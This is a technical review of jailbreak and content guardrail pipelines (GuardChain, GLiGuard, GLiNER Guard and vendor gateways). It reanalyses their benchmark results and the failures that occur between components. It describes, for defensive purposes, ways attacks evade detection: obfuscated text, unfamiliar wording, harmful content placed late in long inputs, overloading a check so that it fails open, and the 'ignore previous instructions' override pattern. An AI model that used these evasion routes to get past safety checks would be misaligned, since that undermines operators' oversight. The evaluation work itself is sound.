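GuardChain (2026) is a jailbreak detector that combines a blocking chain with a cascade for uncertain cases. Its first stage uses regular expressions to look for shell commands and signs of prompt injection. The second stage, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees and runs on a CPU. It uses TF-IDF features, which represent a prompt by its words and character sequences and give more weight to rarer ones. The third stage, Mamba-130M, is a neural network with 129 million parameters that runs on a GPU.

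LightGBM gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1. The pipeline blocks a prompt that scores above 0.65, allows one below 0.35, and escalates anything in between to Mamba.

The developers collected 43,523 different prompts from nine public sources and set up three tests:

- Familiar data: 5,924 prompts from a random split of the mixed sources, 3,168 of them malicious.
- Obfuscated text: 5,924 prompts disguised with character substitutions, small misspellings and unusual Unicode characters.
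- Unfamiliar attacks: 3,296 prompts from five sources, with the other four sources reserved for training. All but 100 of these prompts are malicious.

The next table compares the full pipeline with whichever of its two classifiers does better alone. Delays are averages for requests processed one at a time.

| Test | Better single model | Its F1 | Its delay | Pipeline F1 | Pipeline delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
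| Familiar data | LightGBM | 0.968 | 49.4 ms | 0.911 | 32.8 ms |
| Obfuscated text | LightGBM | 0.948 | 65.7 ms | 0.942 | 39.0 ms |
| Unfamiliar attacks | Mamba | 0.981 | 24.3 ms | 0.573 | 42.8 ms |

The pipeline has a lower F1 than the better single model in all three tests. No single model came first in every test, and a developer doesn't know in advance which kind of traffic will arrive. But Mamba alone also beat the pipeline on familiar data, with an F1 of 0.960, and came close to it on obfuscated text, with 0.927. Taken at face value, these results favor running Mamba on everything.

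GuardChain's developers justified the cascade partly by comparing Mamba's errors with those of another CPU classifier, a support vector machine (SVM). Only 23% of the errors overlapped on familiar data, which they took as confirmation that the two models fail on different inputs. The errors do mostly differ, but they coincide more often than chance would predict. Both models are right about 96% of the time, so independent errors would coincide on only 9 or 10 of the 5,924 prompts. If the 23% refers to all the prompts that at least one model got wrong, the two models shared about 89 errors, roughly nine times as many.

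### Why adding regular expressions lowers F1

LightGBM alone scores an F1 of 0.968 on familiar data. Adding the regular expressions in front of it lowers F1 to 0.909, and then adding Mamba behind it raises F1 only to 0.911. Counts in the paper's appendices suggest that false alarms from the regular expressions cause the drop.

The first stage, a set of regular expressions, decided 1,051 of the 5,924 familiar prompts. It probably blocked all of them, because on the unfamiliar test it decided only one prompt, an attack, and passed on the rest. LightGBM alone catches 3,037 attacks, misses 131 and wrongly flags 68 harmless prompts. If its verdicts on the remaining prompts stay the same, each block the first stage adds either catches one of those missed attacks or stops a harmless prompt. For F1 to fall to 0.909, the regular expressions must have wrongly blocked at least 410 more harmless prompts,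 nearly four in ten of the prompts they decided. That would raise the false positive rate from 2.5% to at least 17%.

If an earlier stage wrongly blocks a prompt, later stages can't correct the mistake because they never see the prompt. Mamba received only 1.9% of the familiar prompts, so it had little opportunity to change the result.

Two other results fit this explanation. On obfuscated text, where many patterns fail to match, the first stage settled only about 4.5% of prompts and F1 fell by just 0.006. The developers also tested a cascade of LightGBM and Mamba with a margin of 0.10, apparently without the regular expressions. On familiar data, it scored 0.9705, against 0.9701 for LightGBM alone. That gain is negligible, and other cascades have improved more clearly on a single model, but this cascade avoided the large loss.

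A team with a similar pipeline could use the regular expressions to escalate a prompt instead of blocking it. LightGBM or Mamba could then clear a harmless prompt that contains a suspicious phrase.

### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar attacks

The first two stages catch 889 of the 3,196 unfamiliar attacks (28% recall), and Mamba raises the total to 1,286 (40%). GuardChain attributes the misses to confident miscalibration, meaning that LightGBM gives wrong answers with scores well away from the threshold. Its explanation is that TF-IDF gives almost no weight to words absent from the training data. LightGBM therefore confidently scores an attack in new words as harmless, and the pipeline passes it without running Mamba.

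LightGBM confidently passed between about 1,640 and 1,910 attacks, or 51% to 60% of the total, without escalating them to Mamba. The developers put this number at 2,307, or 72%, but their figure counts all the attacks missed before Mamba ran, including 397 that were escalated and that Mamba then caught. Subtracting those leaves 1,910 misses. Mamba may have received and misjudged some of these, but at most about 270, because only about 670 prompts reached it, including the 397 attacks it caught.

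Confident miscalibration is still the main cause of the low recall. The LightGBM model confidently passes at least 51% of attacks, so even a perfect third stage could raise recall to at most 49%. With the same model, recall can go higher only if more inputs are escalated. Widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 raised F1 on this test from 0.478 to 0.573 and changed F1 on the other two tests by no more than 0.002.

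A separate experiment on obfuscated text shows how much escalation a weak first stage can require. Raising the margin from 0.05 to 0.35 increased the share of prompts the cascade escalated from 3.6% to 34%, but its score rose from 0.346 to only 0.645.

Those scores conflict with the 0.948 that LightGBM achieves on obfuscated text in the main results. The most likely explanation is that the developers trained the better-scoring version on obfuscated prompts, although they say the models in the test train on ordinary text. If so, the main results show that LightGBM can learn to recognize these types of obfuscation, and the separate experiment shows how it performs when it hasn't seen them before.

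The developers also tried replacing the fixed margin with a small model that learned when to escalate, much as Jitkrittum and colleagues had done. F1 rose from 0.971 to 0.980 on familiar data, with only 1.1% of prompts escalated, but fell from 0.387 to 0.314 on obfuscated text. The small model was trained only on familiar data, where LightGBM's confidence is usually justified, so it learned to rely too heavily on that confidence.

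A specialist model can do worse on tasks outside its specialty, as the developers' separate test on toxic content shows. Mamba trained first on general safety tasks and then on jailbreaks, and its F1 for toxicity fell from 0.628 to 0.301 during the second phase. Yet the fixed margin escalates 99.5% of the toxicity prompts to Mamba, because LightGBM's best threshold for them is 0.15 and a margin of 0.15 on either side covers every score from 0 to 0.30. The developers report an F1 of 0.797 for the pipeline on this task, which is hard to reconcile with Mamba's score of 0.301. They recommend a separate margin for each task.

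### How good is Mamba on the unfamiliar attacks?

This test is a poor measure of Mamba, even though Mamba's F1 of 0.981 is far above the pipeline's 0.573. Since 97% of the prompts are malicious, a program that flagged everything would score 0.985. Meta's Prompt Guard did almost that, flagging all 100 harmless prompts and scoring 0.984, slightly above Mamba.

Mamba alone wrongly flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, and the pipeline flagged 7. Neither rate is precise, because the harmless prompts are few and all come from one source, but the difference is too large to be chance. Mamba alone catches 97.5% of the attacks in this test, but its false positive rate is too high for most applications. The pipeline misses most of the attacks. F1 obscures this trade-off because the test contains so few harmless prompts.

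It is also doubtful that the attacks were new to Mamba. The developers trained separate versions of LightGBM for different tests but used one version of Mamba for all three. They say its second training phase covered jailbreaks and obfuscated text, but they don't say which sources it used. If it used the random mix of all nine sources, Mamba had already been trained on prompts from the five sources the test was supposed to hold back.

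Results for other models suggest how much that would matter. The table gives each model's F1 on the unfamiliar test after two kinds of training. LightGBM's higher score comes from an experiment built around the familiar data, but the paper doesn't state what data the model was trained on for that score.

| Model | Test sources held back from training | Trained on the mix of sources |
|---|---|---|
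| LightGBM | 0.412 | 0.991 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.645 | 0.969 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.795 | 0.997 |

Even LightGBM, whose failure is supposed to be due to confident miscalibration, does very well once its training data includes the right sources. That training data may also include some of the test prompts themselves. The test uses 3,296 prompts, nearly all of the 3,433 that its five sources contained before duplicates were removed. The training set for familiar data has 27,641 of the collection's 43,523 prompts. A random sample of that size would include more than half of the test prompts, unless the developers took them out.

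Mamba's score is in the range of the models trained on the mix, so it may have trained on the same data. The comparison between 0.981 and 0.412 therefore can't show that Mamba's design generalizes better to new attacks. GuardChain's developers conclude that Mamba recognizes an attacker's intent where the simpler classifiers rely on surface wording. To test this, they would need to retrain Mamba on the four training sources alone. Retraining would probably worsen the pipeline's result too, since the 397 attacks Mamba recovered came from the same test.

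### What the pipeline saves

The pipeline is slower than Mamba alone in all three tests because LightGBM on a CPU takes longer than Mamba on a fast GPU. It is faster than LightGBM alone, which the developers attribute to the regular expressions settling 18% of familiar prompts before LightGBM runs. Skipping LightGBM for 18% of prompts would only cut the average from 49 ms to about 41 ms, but the developers measured 32 ms with those two stages. On the unfamiliar test, the regular expressions settled only one prompt, yet the reported delay still fell from 49 ms to 37 ms. Much of the difference probably comes from how the developers timed the runs.

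The argument for the pipeline is therefore its lower cost. The developers estimate that a million requests would cost $2.77 with LightGBM and $6.80 with Mamba. They estimate $3.58 for the pipeline on unfamiliar attacks, which they describe as roughly half the cost of running Mamba on everything. They calculated this by pricing 80% of prompts at LightGBM's rate and 20% at Mamba's. But escalated prompts have already been through LightGBM, so they should incur both charges. This brings the total to about $4.15, a saving of 39% instead of 47%.

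All these costs are estimates. The developers multiplied delays measured on their own machines by Amazon's rental prices for different hardware, and assumed that each machine handles one request at a time and is never idle. A company that keeps a GPU running for the 20% of prompts that need it might save less.

By the same method, the pipeline costs an estimated $2.40 or so per million requests on familiar data, about 36 cents less than LightGBM alone. But the pipeline also wrongly blocks at least 15% more of the harmless prompts in the test.

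## What goes wrong between the parts of a pipeline?

A pipeline can fail even when each of its checks works well alone, because each part depends on the form of the text, labels and scores it receives from the others. For example, if a detector finds a customer's card number but reports an end position that is too early, the online shop's software will leave some of the digits unmasked.

### How post-processing can reverse a ranking

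GLiNER Guard is a family of small encoders that label harmful content and find personal data in a single pass. Its developers also call it GLiGuard, a name it shares with a different system by Zaratiana and colleagues. In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested three versions of it and two general-purpose GLiNER2 models on synthetic Russian messages containing personal data. They scored each model alone and then inside their production pipeline.

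The pipeline adds three things to the model:

- Fixed patterns find data with a regular format, such as card numbers.
- Label mapping translates the model's labels into the pipeline's. GLiNER Guard's training data has separate labels for a person, a first name and a last name, for example, while the pipeline has only NAME.
- Span merging joins neighboring pieces of text into one span, which is a stretch of text with a start, an end and a label.

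A prediction counts as correct only if its start, end and label all match the reference. The table gives F1 out of 100, with models ordered by their standalone scores on names.

| Model | Names, alone | Names, in pipeline | Addresses, alone | Addresses, in pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER2 Multi | 85.2 | 60.6 | 5.2 | 52.1 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 83.1 | 52.3 | 6.6 | 54.6 |
| GLiNER Guard, compact uni-encoder | 74.6 | 75.7 | 0.5 | 65.9 |
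| GLiNER Guard, compact bi-encoder | 63.7 | 69.5 | 0.0 | 68.7 |
| GLiNER2 Large | 27.8 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 35.9 |

The models initially score near zero on addresses because they split them up. A model might label "12 Mill Lane" as a street, "Flat 3" as a unit and "Leeds" as a city. This covers the whole address but scores nothing, because the benchmark only accepts a single span. Merging the pieces raises the score to between 52 and 69 for every model except GLiNER2 Large. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of a privacy problem, since masking the three pieces separately would hide the address almost as well.

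The same steps hurt name detection in the two models that do it best alone. Omni loses 31 points and finishes behind both compact models. Minko and colleagues suggest that Omni and GLiNER2 Multi more often predict fragments of a name. That can't be the full explanation, because the standalone test also required exact boundaries and Omni usually got them right. Something in the pipeline, perhaps the labels it requests or its merging rule, must have turned correct spans into incorrect ones. Switching off one step at a time would show which step is responsible, but the developers report no such test.

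With only 70 examples of each type of data, the compact uni-encoder's gain of 1.1 points could be chance, but Omni's drop is too large for that. The drop is hard to see in the pipeline's average across all 13 types of personal data, which is 86.2 with the compact uni-encoder and 83.5 with Omni, because the fixed patterns give identical results on 11 of them. A team that upgraded from the compact model to Omni because of Omni's standalone score would make its handling of names much worse, and might not notice.

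Other detectors make boundary errors too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that spaCy, a language-processing library, labeled "Raymond Shannon dob 09/20/1987" as a single name, so software set to mask names and keep dates would mask both. An LLM in the same tests produced 14 answers that weren't valid JSON, the data format the next step needed, and the study counted these as complete detection failures.

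### Labels and actions that don't match

Each part of a pipeline has its own list of labels, and someone has to keep the lists aligned. Cloudflare's gateway for AI applications runs Llama Guard 3, and developers use category codes, such as S5 for defamation, to choose what to block, flag or ignore. According to Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, the gateway doesn't evaluate S14, code interpreter abuse, although the model has that category. Cloudflare may also change the underlying model. If a developer replaced Llama Guard with OpenAI's moderation service, which has no defamation category, a rule to block defamation would never trigger, and the software might not report an error.

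Parts of a pipeline can also support different actions. Suppose the shop wants to mask card numbers and let the rest of the message through. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that Model Armor doesn't pass the masked text back to the platform. In blocking mode, it blocks the whole message, which would stop the customer's refund request. Microsoft's agent builder, Copilot Studio, accepts only "allow" or "block" from an outside security service. Pangea, which sells such a service, therefore treats a masking rule as report-only and allows the request, which would let the card number through.

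### Different versions of the same text

Checks often clean up text before analyzing it, for example by removing extra spaces or standardizing unusual characters. If only one check does this, the checks run on different versions of the message. Cleanup can also shift character positions. Suppose a detector removes one extra space and then finds a 16-digit card number at characters 60 to 75. In the original message, the number is at characters 61 to 76, so software that masks characters 60 to 75 of the original will hide a space and 15 digits, leaving the last digit visible.

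Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, classified 150 production incidents in systems that combine several AI components and attributed seven to mismatched text encodings. Sundar and Morabia (2026), in *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration*, describe a related problem at eBay, where personal-data detection, moderation and format checks ran as separate services and different teams wrote "similar" rules in slightly different ways. The replacement system extracts text from images and standardizes whitespace, timestamps and regional formats once, before any check runs. Sundar and Morabia don't report error rates for the old system, so it isn't clear how much the new system helped.

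An early step can also remove something that a later one needs. The sample code in Arize's *Designing Realtime Guardrails* masks any run of 13 to 16 digits as a card number before the text reaches the assistant. If the shop's courier used 14-digit tracking numbers, the code would mask those too, and the assistant couldn't look up the parcel.

Length limits differ too. Each filter in Model Armor has its own token limit, and Google Cloud warns that accuracy falls beyond that limit without returning an error. Cloudflare splits long text into chunks and checks each one. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber's guardrail for customer-facing agents rejects prompts above 4,096 tokens, which make up 2.1% of production traffic, and that the rate of wrongly blocked requests in production is below 1%. If most of the long prompts are harmless and the application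 turns them away, the length limit blocks more legitimate requests than the classifier's mistakes do.

### Thresholds that depend on each other

Thresholds are chosen for a particular model's scores, so retraining the first stage of a cascade changes what the second stage receives. Suppose the shop's first check blocks messages that score above 0.9, passes those below 0.1 and sends the rest to the second stage. The team retrains it, and its recall at a threshold of 0.5 rises from 92% to 93.5%. But the new version also gives scores closer to 0 or 1, so fewer attacks fall in the middle range and reach the second stage.

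| Share of attacks | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| First check blocks | 90% | 92.5% |
| First check escalates | 6% | 2% |
| First check passes | 4% | 5.5% |
| Second check catches 90% of those escalated | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Whole cascade catches | 95.4% | 94.3% |

The first check has improved, but the cascade catches fewer attacks. The second check may do even worse than assumed in the table, because the attacks that still reach it are probably harder. Retraining could also lower the first check's confidence scores, which would send the second check more traffic than it can handle.

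A vendor's update can cause the same problem. OpenAI's 2024 moderation upgrade recalibrated the scores and added harm categories, so developers who switched had to recheck their thresholds and label mappings.

Paul and Nandy describe a similar mismatch in a company's document search. The software found documents by comparing embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new embedding model, but the software still encoded questions with the old one. Average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the search kept returning the usual number of documents. For nine days, until a user complained, the LLM wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text. A minimum similarity of 0.62, which they used in their own test system, would have caught this. The threshold would need resetting after a planned change of embedding model.

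### When a rule outranks the model

Minko and colleagues' pipeline uses fixed patterns for phone numbers whichever model it runs. The patterns score 60.4, which is better than the compact uni-encoder's 21.8 but worse than Omni's 87.2, so the pipeline replaces Omni's answers with worse ones. The same happens with passport numbers, where Omni scores 60.6 and the patterns 49.6. On card numbers, however, the patterns score much higher than Omni, 95.5 to 69.4. The team would therefore need to choose between rule and model for each type of data, and choose again whenever the model changes.

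Pal and colleagues at Uber built a classifier that uses an LLM to compare each message with an allowlist, a list of things the agent may do. On a benchmark of 2,000 messages, adding a list of forbidden behavior cut wrongly approved messages from 47 to 20 but raised wrongly blocked ones from 36 to 82. The team kept the allowlist alone as its strongest configuration on the benchmark, and notes that overlapping lists give the classifier conflicting evidence.

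Individual requests can also override administrators' rules. On Google's Agent Platform, if a request names a Model Armor template, that template overrides the project's floor settings, and the platform ignores its own safety filters for that request. An administrator who relies on floor settings therefore also needs to control which templates developers can use.

### When a check doesn't answer

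If a request needs three services that are each up 99.9% of the time, and their outages are independent, all three are up 0.999³, or 99.7%, of the time. In a 30-day month, at least one would be down for about 130 minutes, compared with 43 minutes for a single service. Running the checks in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't improve availability, because the request still needs every answer. If the outages always coincide, availability is 99.9%.

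A check that finishes too late is also unavailable in practice. *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a post on the personal engineering blog tianpan.co, argues that teams usually give guardrails only a fraction of the main model's capacity, so the guardrail overloads first when traffic rises.

A system fails open if it lets a request continue when a check returns no result, and fails closed if it blocks the request. Suppose one of the shop's checks is down for 0.1% of its million requests. Failing open would leave 1,000 requests unscreened, only about one of them harmful, while failing closed would block all 1,000. Failing open looks better on ordinary traffic, but an attacker who can overload the check can choose when it fails, and far more of the unscreened requests would then be harmful. The choice also depends on how serious a miss would be, so the shop might fail open on off-topic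 chat and closed on refunds.

Vendors have chosen different defaults for when a guardrail check doesn't return a verdict. Google's Agent Platform skips screening and continues if Model Armor is unreachable or returns an internal error. Cloudflare blocks the request if the developer has set any category to "block", but lets it through if the categories are only set to "flag". In Copilot Studio, an outside security service has one second to judge an agent's planned action, and Microsoft said when it introduced the feature that no response in that time counted as approval. Pangea's documentation now describes that outcome as configurable.

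Fiddler's guardrail blocks requests by default if its service is unreachable, but lets them through if a detector inside the service fails. A developer who checks only the first setting could wrongly conclude that the guardrail blocks requests whenever any part of it fails. TrueFoundry suggests running a new check in log-only mode first, then having it block violations but let requests through when the check itself fails. It suggests blocking on errors only where strict compliance requires it.

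### Finding the fault

In half of the 150 incidents Paul and Nandy collected, the system passed its health checks while producing wrong output. Teams took an average of 4.2 days to notice these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The collection includes only systems with several components, so it can't show whether a single model would have fared better.

A dashboard that counts HTTP errors would record a correct block by Azure's content filter as a failure and an outage of the filter as a success. According to Microsoft, the application receives an HTTP 400 error when the filter correctly blocks a prompt, but when the filter is down, it receives an unscreened reply with HTTP 200, the code for success. Only an error message inside the response shows that the filter didn't run. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, an older thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported getting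 this kind of error on requests that involved tool calls, one of them for four days.

A useful log records whether each check ran, as well as its verdict. Arize's example gives every check its own entry with a decision and a delay. Uber also records the policy version, which helps its engineers tell whether a jump in blocked messages came from new traffic or a new rule. When a developer sets LangWatch's output check to fail open, LangWatch logs a warning but doesn't add a dedicated field to the request's trace, so unscreened replies are harder to count.

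Someone also has to be responsible for the gaps between parts. In Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*, a security administrator writes the policies and a product administrator applies them. The integration doesn't screen custom agents the organization has built, and each administrator could easily assume the other has covered them.

### The case for separate parts

Separate parts are easier to change than a single model. If the shop replaces its card-number pattern, it needs to retest that pattern and the full pipeline, but its jailbreak detector stays the same. Minko and colleagues trained GLiNER Guard on six tasks at once, from finding personal data to classifying tone, so retraining it to improve one label means testing all six. The compact versions also do poorly on unfamiliar labels. When sorting bank customers' questions by intent in a test, the better one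 was right only 8% of the time, so adding a new category would probably require retraining.

A shared model is also a single point of failure. If it goes down, the shop loses every check at once, whereas separate services can keep one failure from disabling the other checks. Paul and Nandy injected faults into a test system with six components. Giving each component its own memory, connections and request limits cut the share of simultaneous requests affected by a fault from 78% to 28%.

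Uber considered a two-stage design that would compare each message with stored examples and send unclear cases to an LLM. The design was accurate, but Uber would have had to maintain an index of examples as well as the model, so it chose one LLM for both input and output checks instead. Each agent's policy is kept in a separate list, and refining those lists raised benchmark accuracy from 93.2% to 95.9% without retraining. Each new version first runs on sampled live traffic without affecting users, then blocks messages in a limited rollout. Engineers can restore the old version if something goes wrong. The agents still depend on the same model, so replacing it would mean retesting every agent's list.

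## How does one model make all the checks in a single pass?

Suppose the online shop wants to know whether a customer's message is safe, what kind of harm it involves and whether it is a jailbreak attempt. A generative guard such as Llama Guard runs once for each token of its answer, and each run has to wait for the previous one. Answering "unsafe" with two category codes takes several runs, and a guard that writes out its reasoning first may need a hundred or more.

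A single-pass encoder needs only one run, and its input gets longer as labels are added. But it can't generate an explanation for its answer or identify a kind of harm that isn't on its list of labels.

Zaratiana and colleagues argue that using an encoder, which reads in both directions, also helps GLiGuard detect signs of harm late in a long message. Their experiments can't confirm this, because GLiGuard also differs in size and training data from the models it was compared with.

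### How GLiGuard scores its labels

GLiGuard, from the company Fastino, can judge whether a prompt or reply is safe, whether a reply is a refusal, which of 14 kinds of harm a text involves and which of 11 jailbreak strategies a prompt uses. A conventional classifier has a fixed output for each label. With GLiGuard, the software writes the names of the tasks and labels into the input, in front of the message, so a developer can request any combination of these tasks. For *k* tasks and a message of *n* words, the input is

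**z** = *T*₁ *T*₂ … *T*ₖ ‖ *w*₁ *w*₂ … *w*ₙ.

Each block *T* starts with a task marker and the task's name. The labels follow, with a label marker before each one. The double bar stands for a token that separates the labels from the message.

The encoder, DeBERTa-v3-base, converts every token of this input into a list of 768 numbers, called its state. Every token can draw on every other, so the state at a label marker reflects the label, the message and all the other labels. The software keeps only the states at the label markers and passes each one, **e**, through a small network that produces a single number:

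*s* = **w**₂ · ReLU(**W**₁**e** + **b**₁) + *b*₂.

The first layer expands the state to 1,536 numbers, ReLU replaces any negative ones with zero, and the second layer combines the results into the score *s*. The same network scores every label of every task. It has only about 1.2 million of the model's 300 million parameters, so nearly all the comparison between the message and the labels happens in the encoder.

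A message is either safe or unsafe, so for safety GLiGuard converts the scores with softmax, which makes the probabilities add up to 1:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

A message can involve several kinds of harm at once. For harm categories and jailbreak strategies, GLiGuard therefore applies a sigmoid to each label separately:

*p*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*ᵢ)).

For tasks that use softmax, GLiGuard returns the most probable label. For the two tasks that use a sigmoid, it returns every label with a probability of at least 0.5, or the most probable label if none reaches 0.5. Both sigmoid tasks also have a "benign" label.

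Suppose a customer writes, "I could kill for that coffee machine. Where is my parcel?" The shop requests two tasks, the second cut to three labels for brevity. The table shows the input in order, with invented scores.

| Input | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Task marker, "prompt safety" | | |
| Label marker, "safe" | 1.2 | 0.88 |
| Label marker, "unsafe" | −0.8 | 0.12 |
| Task marker, "harm category" | | |
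| Label marker, "benign" | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| Label marker, "violence and weapons" | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Label marker, "privacy violation" | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Separator, then the customer's message | | |

The first task returns "safe". No harm category reaches 0.5, so the second task returns the most probable one, "violence and weapons". Whether the shop accepts the customer's message depends on how it combines the two answers.

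The model processes all the labels in one run, so adding a task could change the scores for the others. Zaratiana's team prepared the model for this by shuffling the labels at every training step, leaving out each label 15% of the time and dropping whole tasks 5% of the time. They don't report how much the scores still change when a developer changes the list of labels.

The training data also links the tasks. People labeled the examples for safety and refusal. GPT-4.1 then assigned a harm category to the unsafe examples and a jailbreak strategy to the unsafe prompts, and all the safe ones were automatically labeled "benign". The model therefore learned nearly the same boundary between "benign" and harmful as between "safe" and "unsafe", so its harm category is not an independent check on its safety label.

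### Accuracy on nine benchmarks

Zaratiana and colleagues compared GLiGuard with six decoders on five prompt benchmarks and four response benchmarks. The table gives average F1 out of 100. Its last column leaves out SafeRLHF, one of the response benchmarks.

| Guard | Parameters | Prompts | Responses | Responses without SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 89.4 | 69.3 | 71.3 |
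| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 88.7 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 88.0 | 82.4 | 88.5 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 87.7 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| NemoGuard | 8 billion | 84.6 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 82.5 | 70.8 | 80.3 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 69.6 | 66.5 | 71.2 |

GLiGuard scores within 1.7 points of the best guard when classifying prompts, with less than a twentieth as many parameters. The largest model in the comparison scores lowest, so size alone explains little of the difference between models.

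The result for responses is less certain because it depends heavily on one benchmark. GLiGuard scores 84.5 on SafeRLHF, 14 points above the next-best guard, but without that benchmark it falls more than six points behind Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. Its lowest response score is 74.3 on XSTest, which tests for false alarms, the mistakes customers would notice most. WildGuard scores 94.7 on the same benchmark.

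The scores may not all measure the same thing. Zaratiana's team describes them as macro-averaged F1, which usually means the average of separate F1 scores for safe and harmful text. But *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports F1 for harmful text only, and its WildGuard scores match those from Zaratiana's team on all eight benchmarks that the two comparisons share. If GLiGuard's own scores average both classes, they aren't directly comparable with the other models' scores.

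Zaratiana and colleagues also read a sample of GLiGuard's mistakes. Many false alarms involved a word that is threatening only out of context. GLiGuard flagged sexual content in a question about whether to invite someone on a date. It also flagged a request to act as an experienced marketer because the request opened by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. The harmful requests it missed included some embedded in long fictional stories.

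Some benchmark labels were doubtful. One benchmark marks "How much is a fatal dose?" as safe, and another marks a request for Frodo Baggins's driver's license number as unsafe. The team concludes that GLiGuard makes fewer real mistakes than the scores suggest. However, they examined only cases where GLiGuard's answer differed from the label. It must sometimes have matched a wrong label too, and the scores count those answers as correct.

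### Combination errors inside one model

GLiGuard returns several answers, and a rule turns them into one verdict. The simplest rule uses only the safety label. Zaratiana's team also tested rules that let a detected harm category, a detected jailbreak strategy, or either one override a "safe" label, as in a blocking chain.

| Rule for prompts | OpenAI moderation set | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average |
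|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety label only | 73.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.0 |
| Harm category can override | 69.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.7 |
| Jailbreak strategy can override | 70.3 | 84.5 | 87.3 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.2 |
| Either can override | 66.9 | 84.4 | 87.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.3 |

With both overrides on, F1 rises from 95.8 to 99.3 on HarmBench but falls from 73.0 to 66.9 on the OpenAI moderation set. The overrides can only add flags, so the fall must come from false alarms. Extra flags raise F1 for harmful text only if the fraction that are correct is more than half the current F1. If the table reports F1 for harmful text, fewer than 37% of the extra flags on the OpenAI set were correct.

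The team chose the harm-category rule as its default because it has the best average. But SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful prompts, so false alarms can't lower a guard's score on them. On the other three benchmarks, the safety label alone averages 82.0, compared with 80.6 for the default rule. Nearly all of the shop's messages are harmless, so it would probably do better with the safety label alone, keeping the harm categories for its logs.

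The default rule blocks the coffee-machine message by mistake, because GLiGuard returns the most probable harm category even when its probability is low. The message's safety label is "safe", with a probability of 0.88, and no harm category reaches 0.5. The rule would also block a message that scored 0.9 for "benign" and 0.51 for violence. The shop could avoid both outcomes by requiring a probability of, say, 0.8 before a category can override the safety label. This needs no retraining, because the shop already has all the probabilities.

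One rule for replies works in the opposite direction, changing the verdict to "safe" whenever GLiGuard labels a reply as a refusal, whatever the safety label was. That prevents false alarms on polite refusals, but a reply that apologizes and then gives the harmful instructions could get through if GLiGuard mistook it for a refusal. The team's published tests of the rules don't cover this rule.

### Safety labels and personal data together

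GLiNER Guard finds personal data in the same pass as its other checks. Minko and colleagues built it on GLiNER2, a general-purpose model that also takes label names as part of its input. GLiNER Guard scores labels for the whole message and compares short stretches of text with each kind of data the developer names, such as "person" or "street".

The model's six training tasks cover safety, attacks, the kind of harm, the user's intent, personal data and tone. Fewer than a quarter of the 467,273 training examples have any personal data marked, because good data of that kind is scarce.

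There are three versions. The uni-encoder, with 147 million parameters, reads the labels and the message together, as GLiGuard does, so it has to process the labels again for every message, even if they never change. The bi-encoder, with 145 million parameters, processes labels and messages separately and then compares the results, so a company can process its labels once and store the results. That suits a platform with hundreds of labels or a different list for each customer. But the bi-encoder turns the label and the message into fixed sets of numbers before comparing them, so it can't use either one to interpret the other. Omni, with 209 million parameters, starts from GLiNER2's trained weights, whereas the team trained the two smaller versions specifically for guardrail work.

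Minko and colleagues compared the three GLiNER Guard models with larger guards on five tests. The strongest larger guard, from Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), averaged 86.4, while the GLiNER Guard models averaged between 73.8 and 76.9.

| Guard | Aegis 2.0 prompts | Aegis 2.0 responses | StrongReject | PolyGuard prompts | PolyGuard responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard, uni-encoder | 80.2 | 75.7 | 98.5 | 66.2 | 48.5 | 73.8 |
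| GLiNER Guard, bi-encoder | 80.2 | 74.4 | 97.7 | 69.5 | 49.9 | 74.3 |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 79.8 | 74.6 | 99.7 | 71.7 | 58.9 | 76.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77.2 | 66.1 | 98.5 | 68.5 | 66.3 | 75.3 |
| WildGuard | 81.5 | 82.7 | 99.5 | 74.7 | 66.1 | 80.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 82.2 | 77.5 | 99.2 | 82.9 | 74.8 | 83.3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 86.4 | 80.4 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 79.2 | 86.4 |

The developers emphasize a different measure, F1 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the number of parameters, on which all three versions beat every rival. That measure favors small models by design. An 8-billion-parameter guard model would need an F1 of about 90 to match the bi-encoder on it. A company deciding how many attacks it can tolerate needs the ordinary F1 score.

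Most of the gap between Omni and YuFeng-XGuard is on PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages. Omni trails there by 14 points on prompts and 20 on responses, compared with about six points on both for Aegis 2.0, which is in English. Omni's encoders are multilingual, but the safety datasets the developers name are in English and Russian, so the model was probably trained on few labeled examples of harm in the other languages. The developers' remedy is to send uncertain cases to a larger guard.

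Long inputs may also hurt the response scores, because the developers trained all three versions on at most 384 tokens, roughly 300 English words, and a reply together with its prompt is often longer. Benchmarks may understate this problem. Na found that an encoder limited to 512 tokens matched a much larger guard, and explains that most public benchmark texts are short or have the decisive part near the start. In real use, customers may paste in long emails, and an attacker can put the harmful part at the end.

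### Does writing labels into the input make a guard flexible?

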